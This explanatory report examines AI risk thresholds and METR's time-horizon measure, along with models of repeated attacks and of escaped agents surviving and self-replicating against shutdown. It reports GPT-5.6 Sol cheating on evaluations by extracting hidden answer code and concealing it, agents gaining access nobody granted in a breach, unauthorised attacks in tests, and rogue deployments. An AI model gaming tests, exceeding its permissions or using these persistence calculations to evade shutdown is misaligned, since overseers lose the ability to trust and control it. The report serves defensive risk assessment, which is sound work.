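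Misuse thresholds also add to the danger, because testing whether a model has reached one requires the developer to remove its safeguards and push it as hard as possible. The developer therefore runs the model in its least restrained form before knowing how capable it is.

A new threshold could combine capability with propensity. It might apply to a model with High cyber capability that attacks outsiders without authorisation in more than a stated share of tests. Choosing the tests would be difficult, since Astra scored 0% on OpenAI's and 29.2% on AISI's. A developer could choose the test that made its model look safer, and a model that recognised a test could behave well only while being tested.

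Better investigations would make such a threshold easier to write. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to answer several questions after an incident, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR's investigation of the breach covered neither question. OpenAI has promised to set limits on misbehaviour during training and to respond according to severity. This would amount to a propensity threshold outside the *Preparedness Framework*, but OpenAI's August report did not specify any rates.

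In the meantime, it would be simpler to keep the capability thresholds and widen the safeguards they trigger. Once a model reached High for cyber, protections against its own actions would apply during training and testing as well as deployment, even if it had behaved well so far. This would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and the research model too if OpenAI had assumed it was at least as capable. Anthropic would have to add a cyber threshold to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* before it could make the same change.

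## How task time horizons are measured

Much of the debate about how far AI agents can get on their own relies on time horizons, a measure METR introduced in March 2025. The usual figure is the 50% horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's former 2-to-8-hour checkpoint also measured tasks this way. METR estimates the horizon statistically from a modest number of software tasks and can no longer measure it reliably for the strongest models of 2026.

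### From tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person 3 seconds. Repairing the input files of a physics simulation takes 9 minutes, converting data between formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes about 8 hours. A computer scores every task. Each task has to be a single piece of work, so METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

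METR then timed people on the tasks. Most were contractors, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same environment as the models and earned bonuses for speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needed 1 hour and another needed 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. METR left out failed attempts, partly because its payment scheme encouraged contractors to give up early. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

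Each model attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and see the results. Every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. On the open-ended research tasks, a model passed if it matched the average score of people who had worked for about eight hours.

Finally, METR fitted a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a skilled human time *t*, the model's chance of success is

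$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\,(\log_2 h_{50}-\log_2 t)\right)}$$

Here *h₅₀* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h₅₀*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The fitting procedure finds the values of *h₅₀* and *β* that best match the model's passes and failures, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. Kwa and colleagues write "log" without a base. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses base 2, which only rescales *β*.

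Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any reliability *p*:

$$h_p = h_{50}\times 2^{-\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)/\beta}$$

### A worked example

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 10.7, or about 3.42 doublings. The log-odds of success are zero at 50% and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 at 80%, so the slope *β* is 1.386 divided by 3.42, or about 0.41. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. On a task of 578 minutes, twice the 50% horizon, Opus 4.5 would have a 40% chance of success.

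The same two numbers determine the whole curve.

| Reliability | Task length on the curve | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 52 hours | Extrapolation beyond the longest task |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | Fitted |
| 80% | 27 minutes | Fitted |
| 95% | About 2 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Extrapolation far outside the data |
| 99.9% | About 0.13 seconds | Extrapolation far outside the data |

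The last row is absurd, since nobody can read a question in an eighth of a second. The 99% figure comes from the same extrapolation and is little more trustworthy, so it does not show that Opus 4.5 fails one in every hundred seven-second tasks. The suite has only 66 tasks that take 30 seconds or less, too few to distinguish a 98% success rate from a 99.9% one, and an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already passed essentially all of them.

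A model with a time horizon of several hours can still fail fairly often at much shorter tasks. On METR's curve, raising reliability from 50% to 80% means choosing tasks about a tenth as long, and each further percentage point requires a larger proportional cut in task length.

The 99% figure is also very sensitive to the slope. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves more than intended. This made every curve slightly too shallow, which lowered the 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models (METR, 2026). Correcting the error cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figures for Opus 4.5 in the example predate the correction, so the true *β* is probably higher and the 99% point longer than seven seconds.

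A few failures on easy tasks can distort the curve in the same way. METR took the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, from about 70 minutes to over 2 hours. By the formula above, its 99% horizon would rise from about 19 seconds to nearly 4 minutes.

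Using a different type of curve would also change the estimated horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. With a half-life of 289 minutes, Opus 4.5 would have a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. But its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, far above the 27 minutes METR reported, so the model fits Opus 4.5 poorly. METR found that the Weibull curve, a more flexible version of the half-life model, predicted held-out results about as well as METR's own curve did.

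In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### What a horizon does and does not mean

A 5-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 5 hours, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for 5 hours. Models that succeed at these tasks are usually several times faster than a person.

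A horizon also doesn't measure how long a model could keep running unsupervised. A simple program can keep a website running for years by restarting it whenever it crashes, although each restart would take a person only a minute. A model with a horizon of several days might lose access to its servers within an hour if someone tried to shut it down. METR's tasks don't involve competing with anyone, and few carry a penalty for a single mistake.

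The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon partly reflects the mix of tasks. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help less than a 50% chance suggests. Ten independent attempts with a 50% chance each would almost guarantee success, but with GPT-5's pattern, even unlimited attempts would solve only about two-thirds of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

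Time horizons are based on how long tasks take someone new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real software problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If that ratio held generally, Opus 4.5's time horizon of 289 minutes would correspond to between about 16 minutes and an hour of an experienced maintainer's time.

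Doubling a model's time horizon does not double how much work a company can hand over to it. METR points out that a model that needs half as many human interventions may fail in more complicated ways, each taking longer to fix. To estimate a research speed-up from a time horizon, someone would have to record how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it and checking its work.

### The larger suite and the trend

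In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, and the number that take 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new tasks changed the estimates for old and new models in opposite directions.

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
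| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

These figures predate the March correction. After the correction, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

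The original study found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. METR later put the figure at about 196 days with both suites, using the old results for models from before 2023. For more recent periods, the new suite gives shorter doubling times than the old one. The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days on the new suite and 165 on the old, and since 2024 it is 89 days on the new suite and 109 on the old.

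Forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates is used. Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours requires about five doublings. That would take about 32 months at one doubling every 196 days, but less than 15 months at one every 89 days. The faster rate is based on fewer models, and part of the difference between the suites comes from which tasks METR happened to add.

METR is nevertheless more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. An unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimates for all models but leaves the slope of the trend much the same. If every horizon were half as long as METR thinks, the trend would reach any given length one doubling later, or about seven months at the long-run rate. But a developer that tied a safeguard to a fixed length, such as 8 hours, would need an accurate estimate for the individual model.

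### Why the strongest models are hard to measure

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, there is very little data on where its success rate drops to half. METR's February progress report (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to estimate when models might handle a working month or year, leaves out every model with a horizon above 16 hours.

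The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain. METR has measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and estimates the rest. Across the whole suite, 29% of task lengths are expert estimates. METR's analysis in March suggested that 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the true length, and that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3.

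Random errors of this size probably inflate the horizons of the best models, because METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of tasks with the longest recorded times. METR thought that correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. METR also drops failed attempts, which probably biases horizons in the other direction by making long tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have needed the most time are often the ones who give up.

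A few tasks can substantially change a leading model's result. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Much of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on some of these, while the previous generation had rarely or never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that the model was simply very good at this type of problem.

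Nguyen and Fithian question another assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and found that it barely rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may be partly because METR's contractors spent 25 to 75% of their time on short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which makes easy tasks look longer.

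The finding doesn't overturn the trend. When Nguyen and Fithian measured the models' general ability on these tasks without converting it to minutes, the results closely matched METR's plot. METR's plot may therefore rank the models well even where the conversion to human time is poor. The relationship could become flatter or steeper again for tasks longer than any in the suite, so the step from 30 to 300 hours may not resemble earlier ones.

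Cheating has recently become an even larger problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
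|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

None of the three ways to score cheating attempts is clearly right. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model for work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval then extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three resulting figures robust. It relied instead on other test results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

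### Horizons in other kinds of work

A horizon measured on software does not carry over to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other tests and found fairly similar horizons for maths, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because the models were bad at perceiving what was on the screen. If that ratio had still held for Opus 4.5, its 289-minute horizon on software would have corresponded to 3 to 7 minutes on visual computer use.

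Epoch AI, a research institute, describes a similar gap in older models. The best systems scored a little over 40% on a test of simple computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. Yet AI can find information within moments in texts that would take most people days to read. AI is further behind on physical work. In its January note, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

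In some fields, the length of a task hardly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos, and doubted that a horizon was a sound measure there. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although higher-paid jobs should generally take longer. When the relationship is this weak, the fitted curve is almost flat, and a small change in success rate could move the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time from minutes to days.

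METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, even in software. They come with clear instructions and an automatic score, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues took the tasks that take a minute or more and counted how many of 16 kinds of "messiness" each one had, such as limited resources, irreversible mistakes and the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2, and none had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

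Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with what the task's length would predict. At that rate, a model's success rate on a research paper with 12 points would be about 71 percentage points lower than on an average task. This is impossible for a model that starts with a 50% chance of success, so the suite provides little basis for predicting success on work this messy. The effect may also be exaggerated, since the researchers chose the 16 factors partly because they expected models to struggle with them.

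The best reason to take the trend seriously anyway is that models improved on both messier and tidier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier half and the tidier half. If messiness were a fixed barrier, the gap between the two halves should have widened. But even the messier tasks were far tidier than a research project, and the comparison ends before the models of 2026.

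Automatic scoring may also make models look more useful than they are. METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole, not just whether it passed the automatic tests. Developers can train models on any task that a computer can grade, so models get far more practice on tidy problems than on messy ones. METR is therefore trying to write tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on, which it admits is hard.

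## How much autonomy each kind of harm requires

Few of the harms in the three frameworks depend on a model succeeding 50% of the time, the rate used to calculate the usual time horizon. A hacker who can attack a hundred companies may be satisfied with a model that fails 95 times. A laboratory that has to check and redo a model's work needs it to fail much less often, and an escaped model that people are trying to delete may not survive a single serious mistake. Developers therefore need a different measurement for each harm, and some of these measurements depend on people as much as on the model.

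### A measure for each harm

| Harm | What to measure | Why it fits | What a longer horizon adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | The rise in people's success rate with the model, compared with a baseline | A person runs the project and can ask many short questions | Little, unless the model does the whole job without human intervention |
| One-off cyber damage | The chance of at least one success in all the attempts an attacker can make before defenders react | One success may be enough, and failures can be cheap | Longer attacks on harder targets |
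| Automated AI research | How much of the research staff models could replace at competitive cost, and how much faster AI progress becomes | The danger comes from speed, which replacement alone does not determine | Less human supervision, if the quality of the work holds up |
| Lasting disempowerment | How long AI systems keep running, or keep their influence, while people try to stop them | The harm is people's inability to regain control | Better planning, but no information about the opposition |

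For biological and chemical misuse, the quantity is the difference between *p₁* and *p₀* in the uplift formula. Hong and colleagues measured this difference directly in a laboratory trial. The other three are harder to measure.

Thresholds for automated research need to measure both how much of the work AI can do without people and how much this speeds up progress. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that AI could carry out all the experiments and engineering while people still chose the direction, and that progress might then speed up enormously. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called for the government to build the capacity to pace automated research. IFP, a US think tank, later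 found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but considered the resulting acceleration less well understood.

Models with long horizons can also speed up work only modestly. METR's *Featured Research* summarizes a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, when the best public models had horizons of about 12 hours. The median worker reported that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR suspected that this estimate was too high.

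For lasting disempowerment, the closest existing assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how well it would withstand security and monitoring. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but not make them highly robust, and it expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

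This assessment covers opposition, which a time horizon leaves out. But it is a judgment based on many kinds of evidence, so others can't reproduce it as they could a test score. METR also let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information, so a company could have kept bad results out of the report.

### Repeated attacks

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success each time it attempts a particular kind of attack, and an attacker uses it 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

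$$1-(1-p)^k = 1-0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

An evaluator who asked only whether the model usually succeeds would consider it incapable of the attack.

The attempts may not be independent, however, because failures can alert defenders. Suppose each failure has a probability *d* of ending the campaign, for example because the target notices and closes the route the attacker is using. The chance of success within *k* attempts is then

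$$p\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}, \qquad r=(1-p)(1-d)$$

where *r* is the chance that an attempt fails without ending the campaign.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.4% |
| 2% | 72% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 9.5% |

Even a small chance of detection greatly reduces the chance of success, and defenders can offset improvements in the model by raising it. If *d* is 10% and a better model doubles *p* from 5% to 10%, the chance of success rises from 34% to 53%. If defenders then double *d* to 20%, the chance of success falls to 36%.

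The outcome may also depend more on the target than on luck. A 5% success rate could mean that one target in 20 has a flaw the model can always exploit and the others have none. A hundred attempts on one target would then have only a 5% chance of at least one success, while one attempt on each of a hundred targets would have a 99.4% chance. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern in software tasks, where a model's repeated attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail.

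The danger is greater when the attacker can choose among many targets. A criminal willing to rob any company can spread attempts across many of them, unlike a government that wants to disable one particular power grid. Spreading the attempts also makes detection less useful, because an alert at one company may not reach the next in time. A software patch that every company installs would restore much of the defenders' advantage.

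The calculation leaves out the size of the damage. A single break-in at a random small business would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. For a threshold based on that definition, *k* should count only attempts on targets where success could cause that much damage, and there may be far fewer than a hundred of those.

### Surviving for a year

Now suppose an escaped agent has a 99% chance of surviving each day, and one fatal failure ends it for good. Its chance of lasting a year is

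$$0.99^{365} \approx 2.6\%$$

An AI system with a 99.9% chance of surviving each day has about a 69% chance of surviving a year. Lasting disempowerment therefore seems to require extreme reliability, which would make it a distant danger, since even the strongest models fail at some short tasks.

That argument assumes that the agent can't recover from errors and has no copies. Most mistakes aren't fatal to a system that notices them. If the agent makes a potentially fatal mistake on 1% of days but recovers nine times in ten, its daily survival rate is 99.9%. Recovery alone then raises its chance of lasting a year from 2.6% to 69%.

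Copying helps even more. Suppose the agent keeps three copies running on different companies' servers and replaces any lost copy within a day. It would lose everything only if all three failed on the same day, which has a one-in-a-million chance if the failures are independent. Over a year, that risk would add up to about 0.04%.

But the copies might not fail independently. If they all pay for their servers from one account, and the 1% daily risk is that a bank will freeze it, three copies are no more likely to last a year than one, and the chance returns to 2.6%.

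How well current models recover from trouble outside software is uncertain. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR noted that agents able to solve many hour-long programming tasks had also made catastrophic errors while stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. Such agents would probably do badly at running an illegal business for a year. But this evidence is old by the standards of the field, and an escaped agent with many copies could learn from the copies that failed.

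### Copies that make copies

An agent can also persist through its descendants. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of leaving two successors before someone shuts it down, and otherwise leaves none. Let *q* be the chance that a single copy's lineage eventually dies out. The lineage dies out either if the copy leaves no successors, or if it leaves two and both of their lineages die out:

$$q = 0.4 + 0.6\,q^2$$

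The equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3, and for a process of this kind the smaller one is correct. A single lineage therefore has a 2/3 chance of dying out. The chance that ten independent lineages all die out is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, so a group of agents can be almost certain to persist even if each agent fails 40% of the time.

| Chance that a copy leaves two successors | One lineage dies out | All ten die out |
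|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | Certain | Certain |
| 55% | 82% | 13% |
| 60% | 67% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 43% | 0.02% |

Defenders can eventually eliminate the population without stopping every copy from spreading. If they lower a copy's chance of leaving two successors from 60% to 50%, every lineage will eventually die out, though this could take a very long time. At 45%, the population shrinks by about 10% per generation, so 10 copies would fall below one on average after about 22 generations, and 1,000 copies after about 66. Responding early therefore helps a great deal, especially if the agents do damage while they survive.

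The calculation for ten lineages also assumes that people remove copies one at a time. A coordinated shutdown could remove them all at once if they used the same cloud companies or left the same traces in network traffic. Suppose a joint operation by cloud companies and governments has a 50% chance of finding every copy. The chance that all ten lineages die out is then about 51%, not 1.7%. With a thousand lineages, the chance would still be at least 50%.

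The operation has to be thorough, because a single missed copy has a one-in-three chance of starting a lineage that never dies out. Defenders' success depends on how quickly they recognize the copies, how much computing power lies outside their reach and whether governments cooperate, none of which evaluators can determine by testing the model alone.

To disempower people, copies of an AI system would have to survive and also gain lasting influence over institutions, infrastructure or the development of later AI systems. Thousands of copies could remain undetected on neglected servers for years without controlling anything people need.

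### Horizon figures in METR's risk judgements

No threshold in the three current frameworks names a task length, now that Anthropic has dropped its 2-to-8-hour checkpoint. The clearest published link between a horizon and a risk comes from METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR considered two dangers that could precede a takeover by AI systems:

- **Automated AI research:** AI makes researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or causes a rapid explosion in capability some other way.
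- **Rogue replication:** AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of people, and avoid being shut down.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR then estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates, and it assumed that OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model 60 days earlier. METR used the 97.5th percentile of the projections as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

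METR thought most other projection methods would give less than 20 hours, and judged even 20 hours too low for either danger to pose a catastrophic risk. The report doesn't give a length at which that risk would begin.

For automated research, METR reasoned that people would still have to review, correct and understand the AI's code. In some areas this probably takes more than a tenth of the time they would have needed to write it themselves, which rules out a tenfold speed-up however quickly the AI works. For replication, an agent would have to hide from police and fraud investigators, which METR expected to require much more reliable and complex operations than its tests measure.

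METR also allowed for errors in its measurement. Counting all successful cheating as legitimate and removing seven faulty tasks raised the model's horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 15 hours after six months, still below 20 hours. METR also gave the model five attempts at each of two software projects that would probably take a skilled person more than 20 hours, and the model failed every attempt.

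METR's later assessments relied much less on horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | METR's judgement | Role of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | Slightly better models very unlikely to reach either danger | Part of the evidence |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2 hours 42 minutes | Very low takeover risk from OpenAI's agents over the next six months, if trends held | Central |
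| Claude Opus 4.6 (reviewed May 2026) | About 12 hours | Very low risk of catastrophe from automated research | Background |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored cheating | No full automation of AI research; below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement | METR considered no figure robust |

Even for GPT-5, the case relied on more than the time horizon. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that an AI monitor checked the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and that OpenAI answered a checklist about anything that could make the results misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to much stronger models would take considerable work.

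When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own evaluations and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating an important field of research.

The November forecast held up fairly well for OpenAI. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours under METR's standard scoring, below the forecast's worst case for April, though the other scoring methods put it far above that. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May, on a newer set of tasks that tends to give recent models longer horizons. The forecast covered only OpenAI's models, so applying it to the whole industry would have underestimated the fastest developer within six months.

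METR did not assess misuse in November, and it deliberately left out sabotage inside AI companies. The 20-hour figure therefore provides no reassurance about biological weapons, criminal hacking or a model that corrupts its developer's research.

### The case for one general measure

The best argument for a single horizon measure is that many dangerous abilities depend on the same general skills. A model that can break a large problem into steps, notice its mistakes and try another approach becomes better at writing software, attacking networks, doing research and keeping a server running. METR found fairly similar rates of improvement across nine benchmarks in areas such as science, maths, robotics and computer use, although the horizons were very different.

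A steady trend can also give early warning, which a pass-fail test does not. Suppose a developer believes a horizon of 20 hours would be dangerous and needs six months to prepare its safeguards. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, as METR estimated for models since 2024, the developer has to start when its best model reaches about 5 hours. If it doubles every 196 days, the long-run rate, the developer can wait until about 10 or 11 hours.

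A general measure is also easy to understand and compare. Nguyen and Fithian criticize METR's method, but they regard expressing ability in human time as the measure's central idea. Outsiders can apply the same tests to any public model, but they usually can't see the evidence a developer collects about its own laboratory.

Alternatives to capability tests are often less informative than they sound. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest risk an employee could report was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish someone who thought the chance was 45% from someone who thought it was zero.

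Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own horizon estimate is rough and has a wide interval, which are serious problems, but it came from watching models work and did not depend on what the developer's staff believed.

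### The case against one general measure

The same time horizon can mean very different things for different harms. OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, as High for biology but concluded that it did not reach High for self-improvement. No single cutoff on the horizon could have produced both answers, because the model would have been on the same side of it in both areas.

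A warning based on a model's 50% time horizon could come much too late for one-off damage. On METR's original curve, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of under 5 hours, but an extrapolated 20% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person about 52 hours. If an attacker used it to try a 52-hour attack on 20 separate targets, the chance of at least one success would be almost 99%.

A developer that waited for a 50% horizon of 52 hours before adding safeguards would act about 3.4 doublings too late, or about 10 months at the faster rate and 22 months at the slower one. The delay would be shorter if detection limited the attacker to a few attempts, but some delay would remain, because an attacker can use a model long before it succeeds half the time.

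The developer could use the horizon at a lower success rate, such as 5%, but that would be even harder to estimate. A model might pass only one or two of its attempts at the longest tasks, and a single lucky success or undetected cheat could greatly change the result.

A long time horizon may be poor evidence that a model could cause lasting disempowerment, because nobody tries to stop the model in METR's tasks. A model with a short horizon could persist if it copied itself quickly and nobody coordinated a response. A developer that treated a one-month horizon as proof that an AI was uncontrollable might apply its strongest safeguards to the wrong model.

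The measure also becomes less reliable as models become more dangerous. In November 2025, METR checked how high a score its suite could support by combining the best result any agent had achieved on each task. This hypothetical agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, both below the 20 hours METR was reasoning about. Even METR's larger suite stops being reliable at about 16 hours.

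Despite these arguments, developers could still use a horizon to decide when to run more specific tests. If a new model's horizon doubled, for instance, its developer could repeat its tests of hacking, research speed and survival under attack. This approach would miss some models that had improved mainly at biology, which a software horizon hardly measures, so biological tests would need their own schedule.

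### Access, reliance and human response

Some harms depend little on how long a task a model can complete. Anthropic's sabotage threshold requires only moderate autonomy, and a harmful change to training code could be a few lines that a person would write in minutes.

Suppose reviewers catch 95% of the harmful changes they examine. A harmful change then has a 5% chance of staying hidden if they examine every change, and a 90.5% chance if they examine only one in ten. The risk is about 18 times as large, even though the model and its horizon are the same.

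METR recommended in March 2025 that the US government measure how much leading AI developers and other critical industries rely on AI and how far they have automated research. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now divides the assessment into alignment, control, and the acceleration of AI research. For control, an evaluator asks whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught. To answer this, the evaluator needs to know about the developer's permissions and monitoring as well as the model's skill.

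People's responses also affect how bad an incident becomes. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by IST, a US think tank on security and technology, places three incidents from the summer of 2026 at Level 2 of a loss-of-control scale. In one of them, at the UK AI Security Institute, a project maintainer prevented further harm by rejecting the agent's code. His decision did not depend on how long a person would have needed to write that code.

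Capability still matters. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it focused more on capability than alignment because it thought that current models' lack of capability did more than their alignment to limit the risk of catastrophic loss of control. Companies also tend to rely more on models that can finish longer tasks alone, and to give them more permissions. The agents in the Hugging Face breach gained access nobody had given them, so a developer can't assume that a model's access will stay within the permissions it was granted.

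Anthropic expects that a developer's argument against sabotage can at first be fairly simple and rely mainly on what its models can't do. As models improve and this becomes harder to show, the developer will need evidence about restrictions, monitoring and the models' tendencies. Good behaviour may then be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, but warned that if much less misbehaviour was visible in a future model, the model might have learned to avoid detection.
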